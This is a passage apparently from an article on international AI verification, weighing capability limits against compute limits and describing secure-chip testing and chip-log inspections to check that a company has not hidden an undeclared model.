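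Better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations each year, so a limit on training compute needs regular tightening, while a limit on capability applies however the model was trained. A foreign tester could also measure a model's capability without visiting a data centre, if the company gave enough access.

The tester would still need to know that the model was the right one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a secure part of the chip that can confirm which model it is running without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the company. They doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded state. Even if the model's identity were confirmed, the company could have a stronger model that it had not declared. To rule that out, inspectors would need the company's chip inventory and logs to check whether it had enough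 unexplained chip time to train another model.
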